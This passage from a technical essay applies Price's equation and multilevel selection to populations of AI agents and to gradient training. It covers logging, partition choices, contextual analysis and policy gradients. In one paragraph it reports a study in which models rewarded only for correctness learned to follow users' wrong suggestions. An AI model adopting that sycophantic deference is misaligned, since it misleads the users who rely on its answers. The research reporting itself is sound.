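Kin selection theory gives the same threshold. *The Price Equation* (2015) derives a version of Hamilton's rule in which the change in the average trait, times mean fitness, is $(rb - c)$ times the variance of the trait. Here $b$ is the fitness an individual gains from its group's average trait, $c$ is the fitness it loses from its own trait, and $r$ measures how much individuals with the trait tend to be grouped with others that have it. In the example, $b$ is 2, $c$ is 0.5, and $r$ is the fraction of the variance that lies between systems, so the trait spreads if $r$ is above 0.25. For the 8 and 2 grouping, $r$ is 0.36 and the variance is 0.25, so the change times mean fitness is $(0.72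 - 0.5) \times 0.25 = 0.055$, as before.

Chance can create differences between groups if the groups are small. Chuang and colleagues diluted a culture so strongly that only a few cells founded each new group, let the groups grow, pooled them and repeated the process. The share of producers rose from 10% to more than 95% over several rounds. For agents, suppose a developer draws many teams at random from an even mix of sharers and hoarders and pools them again after one round of copying. With $n$ members per team, the variance between teams averages $0.25/n$. Under the invented payoffs, sharing would then spread only in teams of fewer than four. In teams that small, a sharer also gets back much of its own contribution, so it gives up little by sharing.

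### What to log on a real system

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, states the requirement for exact use of the equation: every link between ancestors and descendants, with its strength, and the trait values in both generations. For a system of agents, that means logging the following for each round:

- every configuration present at the start, including those that leave no copies, and the system it belonged to while it earned its fitness
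- its weight in the average, if configurations do not all count equally
- its trait value at the start, measured under the same conditions for all
- each copying event, with parent and child, and with fractions that add up to 1 if a child has several parents
- the trait value of each child at the end
- each deletion, and each new configuration that has no parent
- the times at which the round starts and ends

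Lineage is easiest to record at the moment of copying. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) does this in a simulation of molecular assemblies that grow and split. Whenever a molecule joins an assembly, the program records the member that recruited it as its parent. With these records, the researchers could calculate the between, within and transmission terms after every split. An orchestrator can likewise log the parent's identifier whenever it starts a new agent.

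If several processes alter the copies, trait values should be measured more than once per round. In *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, Bassett, Potter and De Jong calculated the equation's terms in running evolutionary algorithms. They measured offspring before and after each operation so that they could divide the transmission term between mutation and crossover (the mixing of two parents). An engineer could likewise measure agents after a prompt edit and again after a weight update. Individual values are also worth recording, because averages can hide differences in spread. In one of their experiments, both operations had an average effect near zero, but the effects of crossover varied far more, so it produced more of the exceptional offspring that selection could use.

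New configurations without a parent need an extra term. Frank gives a simplified form of an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith. If a fraction $u$ of the next round has no ancestor and an average trait of $\bar z_{\text{new}}$, then

$$\Delta\bar z = (1-u)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w} + u\,(\bar z_{\text{new}} - \bar z).$$

Suppose the developer adds five newly written hoarders to the 35 copies from the original example. Then $u$ is 0.125, and the change is $0.875 \times 0.031 - 0.125 \times 0.5$, or −0.035. Sharing falls to 0.465 even though selection favored it.

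With complete records, the terms must add up to the directly counted change, apart from rounding, so any other gap indicates a bookkeeping mistake. With samples, the match is only approximate. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) could not list every answer a language model might give, so they estimated the covariance from one set of sampled answers and measured the change in the trait on separate sets. Using separate sets let them test the estimate against the measured change. Small populations also make the terms noisy, so Bassett and colleagues used unusually large ones, with 500 parents and 1,000 offspring. Two systems are far too few to establish a reliable pattern, because if their fitnesses differ, the between-system term will be nonzero for any trait in which they happen to differ.

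### Usual errors

Forgetting to weight systems by size can reverse the result. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) includes the weights in the covariance by counting each type once for every individual of that type. If system B has 90 configurations instead of ten, still with 20% sharers, sharing across both systems falls from 0.26 to 0.237. Giving the systems equal weight still produces a between-system term of 0.135 and a within-system term of −0.08, which add up to a rise. The weights are the sizes at the start of the round because fitness already includes growth during the round.

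Omitting deleted units can hide selection completely. For example, suppose a system has three sharers and three hoarders. The developer deletes two sharers, and the other four configurations leave two copies each. The frequency of sharing drops from 0.5 to 0.25 entirely through selection. But if the log covers only configurations that left copies, it contains one sharer and three hoarders with equal fitness, so the covariance is zero and the frequency of sharing appears to have stayed at 0.25. The calculation should therefore include deleted configurations, and whole teams that a developer discards, with a fitness of zero.

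Another common mistake is to mix absolute and relative fitness. Absolute fitness counts copies, while relative fitness divides that count by the population's mean. *The Price equation program* (2018) uses relative fitness, so its version has no $\bar w$ on the left side. In those units the example's terms are 0.077 and −0.046, which add up directly to the change of 0.031. Frank's 2025 paper drops $\bar w$ from the one-level equation but restores it to expand the equation into groups, which makes sense because a single group's mean fitness can differ from 1 even if the population's does not. The most serious mistake is to scale fitness separately inside each system so that every system averages 1. This makes all systems equally fit, so the between-system term becomes zero and sharing in the example appears to fall to 0.451, which would be correct only for fixed rosters.

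Soubki and colleagues faced a smaller version of the problem. Their relative weights average exactly 1 over all possible answers but not over a finite sample, so they subtract the product of the two sample means instead of assuming that the mean weight is 1.

Terms from different arrangements of the equation can't be combined either. Geyrhofer and Brenner (2020), in *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats*, use an unweighted average of the changes within groups and a covariance based on each group's composition at the end of growth. For the invented example, this gives −0.049 within groups and 0.080 between groups, with the same total of 0.031.

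Finally, analysts used to genetics may leave out the transmission term. Suppose a tenth of the sharers' copies stop posting after a prompt edit. The transmission term is then −0.093, and sharing falls to 0.478 although the two selection terms still add up to +0.055. Nettle simulated a similar case with 1,000 singers, each of whom learned from five singers of the previous generation. Selection favored complex songs because their singers attracted more learners, but learners forgot some of the complexity, and songs became simpler over 20 generations. The decline looked almost identical in a second simulation where selection favored simple songs, and in a third with forgetting but no selection.

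## Checking what the two terms say about causes

A between-system term can be positive even if nothing selected whole systems. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier example, with 8 sharers in one system and 2 in the other, are replaced with $w = 1 + z$, so that a sharer leaves two copies and a hoarder leaves one, regardless of their teammates. A developer would produce this pattern by going through a single list of all twenty configurations and copying each sharer twice and each hoarder once.

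Mean fitness is then 1.8 in system A and 1.2 in system B, each 0.3 from the average of 1.5. The proportions of sharers, 0.8 and 0.2, are also 0.3 from their average, so the between-system term is 0.09. The within-system term is 0.16, for a total of 0.25. More than a third of the selection seems to act between systems, although the developer's list didn't show which system each configuration came from.

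Philosophers of biology call this a cross-level by-product. Lehtonen gives the example of good eyesight, which raises the average fitness of any group with many sharp-eyed members but would spread just as well without groups. The groups don't even have to be real. If someone sorted the twenty configurations alphabetically into two lists of ten, and the lists contained six and four sharers, the equation would give a between-list term of 0.01.

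One remedy is to be stricter about what counts as a group. Sober and Wilson define an individual's group for a given trait as the other individuals whose trait affects its fitness. *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha, 2004) examines this definition at length. The example contains no groups under this definition, so there can be no selection among groups. In a repair team, the group for sharing would be the agents that read one message board, while the group for heavy use of computing power might be all the agents on one budget. The definition is sensible, but applying it requires knowing who affects whom, which is usually what the analyst wanted to find out.

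### Contextual analysis

Heisler and Damuth (1987), in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, borrowed a remedy from the social sciences. Contextual analysis treats the average trait of a group as a further property of each member, and uses regression to separate its effect on fitness from that of the member's own trait. For agents in systems, the regression is

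$$w_{sj} = a + \beta_1 z_{sj} + \beta_2 Z_s + e_{sj}.$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the difference in fitness associated with a one-unit difference in the agent's own trait, with the system's average held fixed. $\beta_2$ is the difference in fitness associated with a one-unit difference in the system's average, among agents with the same trait value. The constant $a$ is the baseline, and $e_{sj}$ is the residual from the linear fit. Under Heisler and Damuth's criterion, group selection requires a nonzero $\beta_2$.

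Putting this expression for $w$ into the covariance of fitness and trait gives a second exact partition. The leftover $e$ drops out because least squares makes it uncorrelated with $z$. The covariance of $z$ with $Z$ is just the variance of $Z$, because the deviations of teammates from their own average cancel. With systems of equal size and exact copying,

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \beta_1 \mathrm{Var}(z) + \beta_2 \mathrm{Var}(Z).$$

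For $w = 1 + z$ the fit is perfect, with $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$. Contextual analysis therefore assigns the full 0.25 to selection on individual agents and none to selection on systems. This is correct for a developer working from a single list.

The two partitions use the same information. The coefficient $\beta_1$ equals the within-system term divided by the average variance within systems, and $\beta_2$ equals the slope of mean fitness on mean trait across systems, minus $\beta_1$. It follows that

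$$\beta_2 \mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathrm{Cov}_s(W_s, Z_s) - \beta_1 \mathrm{Var}(Z).$$

Contextual analysis calculates how much of the between-system term the agents' own traits would have produced anyway and moves that amount to the individual-level term.

A regression can separate the effect of an agent's own trait from the effect of its system's average only if agents vary within systems. If one system has ten sharers and the other has none, each agent's trait equals its system's average, so the two effects can't be separated. Systems whose agents all run the same weights with similar prompts will often come close to this case. Even if the coefficients can then be calculated, they may depend on a few unusual agents.

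### When every system has the same output

Contextual analysis also has a problem case, which is soft selection. In soft selection, all groups leave the same number of offspring, for instance because each has a fixed supply of food, and members compete for shares of their group's total. The fixed rosters described earlier have this effect on agent systems. When the original payoffs are rescaled to a mean of 1 in each system, a sharer leaves 0.95 copies in system A and 0.69 in system B, while a hoarder leaves 1.18 in A and 1.08 in B.

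The between-system term is then zero, but contextual analysis gives $\beta_1 = -0.31$ and $\beta_2 = 0.31$. The regression reflects a real effect, since any agent does better among sharers, but only because sharers are weaker rivals for the ten places. System A as a whole gains nothing from its sharers.

| Payoffs | Between systems | Within systems | Contextual, group | Contextual, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
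| Original, $w = 1 + 2p - 0.5z$ | 0.135 | −0.08 | 0.18 | −0.125 |
| By-product, $w = 1 + z$ | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Original, rescaled to equal output | 0 | −0.049 | 0.0275 | −0.0765 |

In every row, the second and third columns add up to the same total as the last two. The two methods split that total differently even in the first row, where both give a positive system-level effect on sharing and a negative individual-level effect.

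Okasha works through a similar case with five groups of ten organisms. Each group produces twenty offspring, and large organisms produce more of them than small ones do. In the Price partition, the change in the frequency of small organisms is −0.21 within groups and 0 between them. Contextual analysis splits the same change into −0.35 from individual selection and +0.14 from group selection.

Okasha nevertheless prefers contextual analysis. Selection on one trait always changes correlated traits too, and biologists routinely use partial regression to separate direct selection from these side effects. A group's average trait is correlated with its members' traits, so he sees no reason to treat it differently. He must therefore accept that group selection can occur even when all groups are equally fit, which seems to contradict Lewontin's principle that selection requires differences in fitness.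 He answers that this principle applies when a group's fitness is its number of offspring groups, whereas both methods define it as the average fitness of the group's members. He doesn't consider his argument conclusive, because a defender of either method can stipulate what "group selection" means.

Earnshaw (2015), in *Group selection and contextual analysis*, also favors contextual analysis where offspring are individuals, and thinks the Price approach suits cases where whole groups produce new groups. He argues that the problem cases for contextual analysis can be resolved, but that in some of them there is no determinate answer to how much of the change was due to the group.

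### One set of fitnesses, two mechanisms

Okasha's preference is harder to defend in a case from genetics. Organisms carry two copies of a gene, so one can treat each organism as a group of two. Suppose organisms with two copies of version A leave 4 gametes (eggs or sperm), those with one A and one B leave 3, and those with two B's leave 2. Suppose also that A gets into two of the three gametes of a mixed organism. The organisms clearly differ in fitness, and the genes inside a mixed organism compete. Yet each A leaves 2 copies and each B leaves 1 whatever its partner, so contextual analysis finds no group effect.

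Those are again the fitnesses given by $w = 1 + z$. The agent example can be rebuilt in the same way if the developer grades whole systems, allots 18 copies to system A and 12 to system B, and then gives each sharer twice as many copies as each hoarder within each system. System A's eight sharers get two copies each and its two hoarders get one each, for a total of 18. At the same rates, system B's two sharers and eight hoarders get 12. Every number in the log matches the log from the developer with a single list. Systems competed in only one of the two cases, so no calculation on such a log, by either method, can determine whether they competed.

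Thies and Watson (2021) conclude in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* that the Price partition and contextual analysis are each correct when their assumptions hold. The Price partition assumes that an agent's own trait matters only relative to its teammates, as in competition for a fixed allotment. Contextual analysis assumes that the trait has the same effect whoever the agent's teammates are. Both methods may be wrong if, for example, agents compete partly within their team and partly across teams. In *Causal models of multilevel selection*, Thies (2022) describes this as a difference in the arena of individual selection, which is the single group in the Price partition and the entire population in contextual analysis.

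They choose between the methods with an experiment that disables the suspected group effect and leaves everything else unchanged. Their example is the water strider, an insect that lives on the surface of ponds and streams. Aggressive males get more matings, but females flee patches with many aggressive males, so every male there mates less. An experimenter could stop the females from leaving. If a male's mating success still depends on how aggressive his neighbors are, he is competing with them for a fixed number of females, as the Price partition assumes. If it depends only on his own aggression, contextual analysis is the better description.

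The equivalent experiment for the agents, which is often easy to run on software but hard to run on insects, is to cut the link between a system's grade and its allotment by giving both systems 15 copies. If the developer had been using allotments, a sharer now leaves 1.67 copies in system A but 2.5 in system B, because it has fewer strong rivals there. If the developer had been using a single list, there was no link to cut, and a sharer still leaves two copies in either system.

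### Whether the levels can be independent

People often describe the two terms as separate forces that can pull in opposite directions. In *What are the 'levels' in levels of selection?*, Eronen and Ramsey require only that parts and wholes each undergo selection separately. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, asks what "separately" can mean when a whole consists only of its parts. He rules out complete independence and uses a weaker test, which is whether one can change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other.

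He tries this on two groups of two. The trait values are 1 and 2 in the first group and 2 and 3 in the second, and each member's number of offspring equals its trait value. The slope of relative fitness on the trait is 0.5 both within each group and between the groups. He then lowers the trait of one member of the second group from 2 to 1 and keeps its offspring the same. The slope within that group falls to 0.25, but the slope between groups rises to 1. Contextual analysis also fails in an example where fitness depends equally on own trait and group average, because the same change lowers the individual coefficient from 0.25 to 0.15 and raises the group coefficient from 0.25 to 0.85.

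This test is severe because it changes one data point without changing the corresponding fitness, and nearly any two statistics from one small dataset would shift together under that change. Developers more often change the rule that turns behavior into copies, and the two methods respond differently to that. If the cost of sharing in the original payoffs rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the between-system Price term falls from 0.135 to 0.117 and the within-system term falls from −0.08 to −0.112, so both terms respond to a cost that falls on individual agents. In contextual analysis, the individual part moves from −0.125 to −0.175 and the group part stays at 0.18. If the payoffs are additive, contextual analysis therefore comes closer to giving the developer two quantities that can be adjusted separately.

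Bourrat proposes splitting the trait into $\alpha$, the value a member has when measured alone, and $\gamma$, the difference that being in the group makes, so that $z = \alpha + \gamma$. Selection on the parts is the covariance of fitness with $\alpha$, and selection on the collective is its covariance with $\gamma$. This version passes his test, provided that one can change $\alpha$ without changing $\gamma$. A similar split of fitness instead of the trait does not pass.

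Isolating a cell from a body is difficult and may kill it, but an agent can run the same job with no teammates and no message board. If the tracer verifies 70% of its results alone and 40% in the team, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is −0.3, and $\gamma$ is useful to know whatever it is called. The method doesn't work for traits that require teammates, such as sharing rate.

### Van Veelen's objection

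The slopes in all of these partitions come from regression, which statisticians use to estimate unknown quantities from noisy data. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), van Veelen objects that the Price equation uses the vocabulary of regression without its method. A statistician first chooses a model and checks it, because coefficients from the wrong model are meaningless. With the Price equation, a straight line is fitted to any data without that step. By this argument, someone who calculates the terms from data has neither modeled the process nor tested a claim about it.

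Contextual analysis can produce a group effect where none exists. Suppose fitness depends only on an agent's own verification rate, but nonlinearly, with $w = 1 + 4z^2$. One system has two agents with rates of 0 and 1, and the other has two with rates of 0 and 0.5. Their fitnesses are 1 and 5 in the first system and 1 and 2 in the second. Contextual analysis gives $\beta_1 = 3.6$ and $\beta_2 = 2.4$, a large group effect, because a linear regression can't fit the curve and the system average absorbs part of the error. Adding a $z^2$ term to the regression reduces $\beta_2$ to zero. The raw data also give a reason to doubt the group effect, since the two agents that never verify have the same fitness even though their systems have different average rates.

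Most defenders of the equation accept that it doesn't test anything and say it was never meant to. Lehtonen reports the usual defense that general models like this organize a theory, while predictions come from narrower models that add assumptions. Nettle grants that the right side of the equation restates the left in another format, but says that critics who call it trivial for that reason miss the point. Frank's inductive use of the equation likewise describes only the two observed populations.

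Gardner, who treats the equation as the definition of selection, adds a restriction that matters for agent logs. Every kind of selection can be written as a covariance, but a covariance represents selection only if one of its two variables is the fitness of the units in question.

The two sides are largely discussing different uses of the Price equation. For a complete log of one round, the between-system term of 0.135 is a fact about that round, even if the analyst's model of fitness is wrong. Using a slope from that log to infer what would have happened under other conditions, or what another pair of systems will do, is an ordinary statistical problem, where the shape of the fitness function and noise both matter. Van Veelen has since moved toward a constructive answer. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) generalizes the Price equation into a family of equations that correspond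 to different models of fitness. As in statistics, an analyst can choose one with too few terms or too many.

### From one round to the next

The Price equation cannot predict the next round, a limitation biologists call dynamic insufficiency. In the original example, sharing rose to 0.531. The same first-round terms can lead to different results in a second round, even under the same payoff rule. If both systems continue with their 22 and 13 configurations, sharing rises again, to 0.564. If the developer first pools all 35 configurations and divides them into new systems with the same mix, the between-system term drops to zero and sharing falls to 0.462.

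The two terms leave out how the agents are grouped and how that grouping changes. Even without reshuffling, a rise in sharing can lead to its own reversal. If the two systems continue undisturbed, sharing climbs to 0.578 after three rounds. By then system A makes up most of the population, few differences between systems remain for selection to act on, and hoarders are still becoming more common inside system A. After six rounds sharing has fallen to 0.476, below its starting level.

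A developer who has only the two terms from last month's log should not extrapolate them. Recalculating the terms every round at least shows when they begin to change.

### Harré's equation for people and AI agents

The cross terms between people and AI agents in *From Firms to Computation* raise a different problem. Michael Harré adds them, without deriving them, to an equation for average performance, $\pi$, in firms. The other terms are a between-group term, a within-group covariance for people and another for AI agents.

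An exact split by class does exist. If a fraction $f_h$ of a group's members are human and a fraction $f_a$ are AI agents, the covariance over all members is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,\pi) = f_h\,\mathrm{Cov}_h(w,\pi) + f_a\,\mathrm{Cov}_a(w,\pi) + f_h f_a\,(\bar w_h - \bar w_a)(\bar\pi_h - \bar\pi_a).$$

This is the two-level Price partition with the classes as groups. Its last term, the covariance between class means, is positive if the class that performs better is also the one that expands.

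Suppose a group has two people, with performance scores of 1 and 3, and two AI agents, with scores of 5 and 7. Each person has one successor, while the weaker agent leaves two copies and the stronger one leaves four. Average performance rises from 4 to 5.25, and multiplying that rise by the mean fitness of 2 gives a total of 2.5 to explain. In the exact split, the covariance among people is zero because they don't differ in fitness. The covariance among agents is 1, and it contributes 0.5 because agents are half the group. The remaining 2 comes from differences between the class means, and is a quarter of the fitness difference of 2 times the performance difference of 4. Most of the improvement comes from AI agents coming to outnumber people, and Harré's equation has no within-group term for that.

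His cross terms can't account for the difference. The paper calculates them over pairs of a person and an agent, weighted by how much the two work together. If all pairs have equal weight, each cross term is zero, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and the right side of his equation is 1. If the weaker person works only with the weaker agent and the stronger person only with the stronger agent, the cross terms add 1 and the right side is 2. If they swap partners, the right side is 0. The true total, on the left side, is 2.5 in all three cases, because it depends on fitness and performance and not on who works with whom. Since the pairing changes the right side but not the left, the equation is not an identity, and the cross terms do not follow from Price's equation.

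Harré's appendix defends the terms as irreducible, on the grounds that they measure different causal relationships. Earlier the paper had chosen the Price equation because covariances need no assumptions about causes. The relationships themselves are plausible, and a firm may well want to know whether its most successful people have its best AI agents. But if a good agent helps its human partner to get promoted, that effect is already in the partner's fitness, and so in the covariance for people. To bring it out, one can regress each person's fitness on their own performance and on their partner's:

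$$\mathrm{Cov}_h(w,\pi) = \beta_1 \mathrm{Var}(\pi_h) + \beta_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\pi_{\text{partner}}, \pi_h).$$

This is contextual analysis with the partner in place of the group. Good AI partners change people's average performance through selection only if better performers are more or less likely than others to have them. Adding a separate cross term would count this effect twice.

Harré's equation addresses a real need. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, complains that the theory has never properly dealt with groups made up of different classes, such as the castes of an ant colony. Mixed teams of people and AI agents are harder still, because an agent may take over a person's job, and the analyst must then decide whether the agent counts as that person's successor.

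### Which partition to report

Damuth and Heisler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that much of the controversy over multilevel selection came from not separating the goals of an investigation. A workable rule for agent systems starts from how the reader will use the numbers.

The Price terms are enough to describe where a change took place, such as how much of last month's fall in verification came from replacing agents inside teams and how much came from dropping teams. The report should call the terms "between-system" and "within-system" and leave out the word "because".

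If the claim is that being in a certain kind of system helped or harmed the agents, and only logs are available, it makes sense to report both partitions. Their group terms differ by $\beta_1 \mathrm{Var}(Z)$, which measures how much the result depends on the choice of method. If the difference is small, either method will do. If it is large, the copying code may show which one to use. The Price partition fits better when each system has a fixed allotment and its members compete for shares of it, while contextual analysis fits better when agents are copied from one common list.

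An intervention is necessary if the code doesn't settle the causal question and someone is about to change the system based on the answer, or if the agents in each system are too alike for the regression to work. One option is to give randomly chosen agents a prompt that makes them share. Choosing them at random also deals with the possibility that sharers were copied for some other quality they had in common. Giving every system the same allotment then shows whether teammates compete with one another. Rewarding the whole team instead of single agents is a larger intervention of the same kind.

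## Treating gradient learning as selection or as transmission

Most AI training adjusts a single set of weights without copying it. The developer measures the model's error on some examples, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The slopes of the loss with respect to all the weights make up its gradient. Gradient descent repeats this step many times. Reinforcement learning often uses the same method to increase expected reward.

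Suppose one update raises the share of reports that the tracer checks before posting from 40% to 50%. If the agent is the unit, the whole change of +0.1 is transmission, because the old tracer has exactly one successor.

The unit can also be a possible report. Its share of the population is the probability that the model produces it, and its fitness is the new probability divided by the old one. Checked reports have a fitness of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and unchecked ones 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. Updating the weights doesn't change whether a given report is a checked one, so the transmission term is zero. The selection term is the covariance, $0.4 \times 1.25 - 0.4 = 0.1$, which equals the whole change.

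These are the same change at different depths of expansion. Write $\pi(a)$ and $\pi'(a)$ for the probability of answer $a$ before and after the update, $\omega(a) = \pi'(a)/\pi(a)$ for its fitness, and $s(a)$ for its trait value. For an agent with fitness $w$ and average trait $z$,

$$w\,\Delta z = w\,\mathrm{Cov}_a(\omega, s).$$

The left side is the agent's contribution to the transmission term, and the right side is selection among its answers. An analyst can use either form but must use the same one for every agent. Otherwise, identical learning will count as selection in one agent and as transmission in another.

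Soubki and colleagues treat answers as the population when they apply the Price equation to language models. They point out that the transmission term reappears if the trait is internal to the model, such as the strength of a signal, because an update can change the trait value of the same text. To prevent this, they measured signals at the twelfth layer of a small model and trained only the layers above it. Over 20 updates, the covariance predicted the changes in 15 of these signals with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

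Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, makes a similar expansion for animals. An animal that survives counts as its own offspring, so its learning is part of the transmission term. A further expansion turns that learning into a covariance between behavior and some predictor of fitness, such as food. But he objects to making behaviors the basic units, because they don't reproduce or die as individuals do, and it is hard to describe how a parent behavior produces offspring behaviors.

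The objection is weaker for language models, because anyone with both versions of the weights can calculate the probability of the same text under each. It still has some force, since the text did not cause its own later probability. Training also differs from Borgstede's equation, in which an event reinforces behavior in proportion to how well it predicts evolutionary fitness. In training, the developer sets the strength of reinforcement with a learning rate, so points can reinforce a behavior even if they have no bearing on whether the developer keeps the agent.

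### The policy gradient as a covariance

The basic policy gradient method, REINFORCE, raises the expected reward $\bar R = \sum_a \pi(a) R(a)$ by following its gradient. That gradient is itself a covariance, which follows from the definition of $\bar R$ and some calculus. Let $g(a) = \nabla \log \pi(a)$, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make answer $a$ more likely. Since $\nabla \pi(a) = \pi(a)\,g(a)$,

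$$\nabla \bar R = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla\pi(a) = E(R\,g).$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, which means that $E(g) = 0$. Subtracting $E(R)E(g)$ therefore changes nothing:

$$\nabla \bar R = E(R\,g) - E(R)\,E(g) = \mathrm{Cov}(R, g).$$

The covariance form shows why subtracting the same number from every reward does not change the expected update. It also shows that the expected update is zero when every answer earns the same reward, however high that reward is.

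This looks like a selection term, but it fails Gardner's test, because reward isn't fitness here. With a small learning rate $\alpha$, the weights move by $\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,g)$, and the fitness of an answer is approximately

$$\omega(a) \approx 1 + \alpha\, g(a)\cdot \mathrm{Cov}(R, g).$$

An answer can become more likely without earning a reward if the weights that favor it also favor well-rewarded answers. For example, suppose the tracer checks half of its reports on crashes and half of its reports on slow queries. One weight controls both habits, and nobody scores the slow-query reports. Rewards for checked crash reports push that weight up until the tracer checks 60% of its crash reports. It now checks 60% of its slow-query reports too, so the checked slow-query reports have a fitness of 1.2 (60% divided by 50%).

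Putting this fitness into the Price covariance gives the change in any trait of the answers:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) \approx \alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, g)\cdot\mathrm{Cov}(s, g).$$

The trait rises if the weight change that raises reward also raises the trait. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" when the reward doesn't target the trait. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions in which a user suggested an answer, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, the effect at the end of training was near zero. The accumulated covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

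Under a different update rule, the natural policy gradient, fitness corresponds to reward. This rule measures the size of a step by how much the answer probabilities change instead of how far the weights move. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) finds that, apart from noise and smaller corrections, the probabilities then follow replicator dynamics, the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory. In this model, an option grows at a rate proportional to its reward minus the average reward.

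The plain gradient differs even in the simplest case, where each of two kinds of report has one adjustable weight and only checked reports earn a point. When half the reports are checked, their share grows by $0.25\alpha$ under the natural gradient and $0.125\alpha$ under the plain one. When a tenth are checked, the figures are $0.09\alpha$ and $0.016\alpha$. Rare rewarded behaviors therefore spread much more slowly under the plain gradient than they would under selection in proportion to reward. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) likewise limits the match to some policy gradients, and warns that it doesn't automatically extend to methods such as independent Q-learning, in which each agent separately learns the value of its own actions.

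### From a population to one set of weights

Frank derives gradient descent differently. His units are whole parameter vectors (for a neural network, complete sets of weights), and he starts with a population of slightly different vectors.

Frank scales fitness to average 1, so the selection part of the change in the average parameter vector is $\mathrm{Cov}(w, \theta)$. With one parameter, this is the variance of the parameter times the slope of fitness. With many, it is $Mf$, where $M$ is the matrix of variances and covariances and $f$ is a list of partial regression slopes, one per parameter. Frank calls $M$ the metric and $f$ the force. The force gives the direction in which fitness improves, and the metric rescales it. A population can't move in a direction in which it doesn't vary, even if the force in that direction is strong.

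The transmission part becomes a bias, $b$, which covers changes to the parameters themselves. In machine learning it includes momentum, the part of a step carried over from earlier steps. Adding noise $\xi$ with an average of zero gives what Frank calls the force-metric-bias law:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = M f + b + \xi .$$

The population then has to shrink to a single vector. In one example, two equally common variants lie at equal distances on either side of $\theta = 1$, and performance is $\theta^2$.

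| Distance of each variant from 1 | Slope of relative fitness | Variance | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
| 0.01 | 1.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The slope approaches 2, the gradient of log performance at that point, but the change approaches zero because the variance does. Frank therefore replaces the metric. He argues that the update depends only on the values of $M$, $f$ and $b$, so they need not come from a population. Gradient descent uses a learning rate instead of the variance, and a rate of 0.1 would give a step of 0.2 here. Newton's method uses the inverse of the curvature of the performance surface, and the optimizer Adam builds its metric from past gradients.

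The limit gives the direction of a gradient step, but the developer or the algorithm has to set its length. The law establishes that selection and gradient learning have the same algebraic form, but not that a single set of weights undergoes selection.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative", meaning that it classifies the parts of an algorithm but can't be used to identify which evolutionary process, if any, the algorithm simulates. He particularly objects that Frank adds the noise without deriving it. Grimmer instead starts from a large asexual population under selection and random mutation, and conceptually divides it into narrow lineages. Each lineage's average climbs the gradient of log fitness, with the lineage's variance acting as the learning rate.

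A lineage spreads out as it mutates, so Grimmer repeatedly narrows the calculation to a random part of it, which introduces drift. For one parameter, the drift must have a variance of about $\mu^2 - (V' - V)$, where $\mu^2$ is the variance of mutations and $V' - V$ is the growth in the variance being tracked. With this drift, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small sample of the data, faithfully simulates evolution. Adam does too, but only after a change to its momentum. However, the derivation assumes that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common its rivals are. In the example of sharers and hoarders, fitness depends on the proportion of sharers in the team, so the result doesn't apply to agents that learn alongside one another.

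Frank's law also has a hierarchical form. He takes the two-level Price equation and writes each covariance as a metric times a force, with subscript $B$ for between groups and $g$ for within group $g$:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = M_B f_B + b_B + E_g\big(M_g f_g + \tilde b_g\big).$$

Here $M_B$ describes how group averages vary, and $f_B$ describes how group fitness depends on them. $M_g$ and $f_g$ are the corresponding quantities for the members of one group. The bias splits into a part common to all groups, $b_B$, and a remainder, $\tilde b_g$. In the original sharing example, the metric and force are 0.09 and 1.5 between systems, and 0.16 and −0.5 within them. Multiplying metric by force gives the earlier values of 0.135 and −0.08, before division by mean fitness.

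If an inner loop makes $K$ updates for each outer one, Frank writes the contribution of one group as a sum:

$$W_g\,\Delta\bar\theta_g = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(M_g^{(k)} f_g^{(k)} + b_g^{(k)}\Big).$$

The terms must be on a common scale before they are added. Over two rounds, system A grows 4.72-fold and its share of sharers falls from 0.8 to 0.722, so the left side of the Price equation is −0.37. If the analyst counts copies afresh each round, the covariances are −0.08 and −0.09, which add up to only −0.17. Dividing each covariance by that round's mean fitness, adding the results, and multiplying by the total growth gives the correct total. Gradient steps avoid the problem because every set of weights has exactly one successor.

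### Loops that keep what was learned

An outer loop can pass on what an inner loop learned, which Frank calls heritable learning, or it can pass on only the inner loop's starting point, which he calls nonheritable learning.

Suppose one tracer starts out verifying 0.4 of its reports, learns to verify 0.7, and then leaves one copy. Another starts at 0.6, learns to verify 0.8, and then leaves three copies. If the copies begin from the starting rates, the average verification rate rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If they begin from the learned rates, it rises to 0.775. Selection contributes 0.05 in both cases, while transmission contributes nothing in the first and 0.225 in the second.

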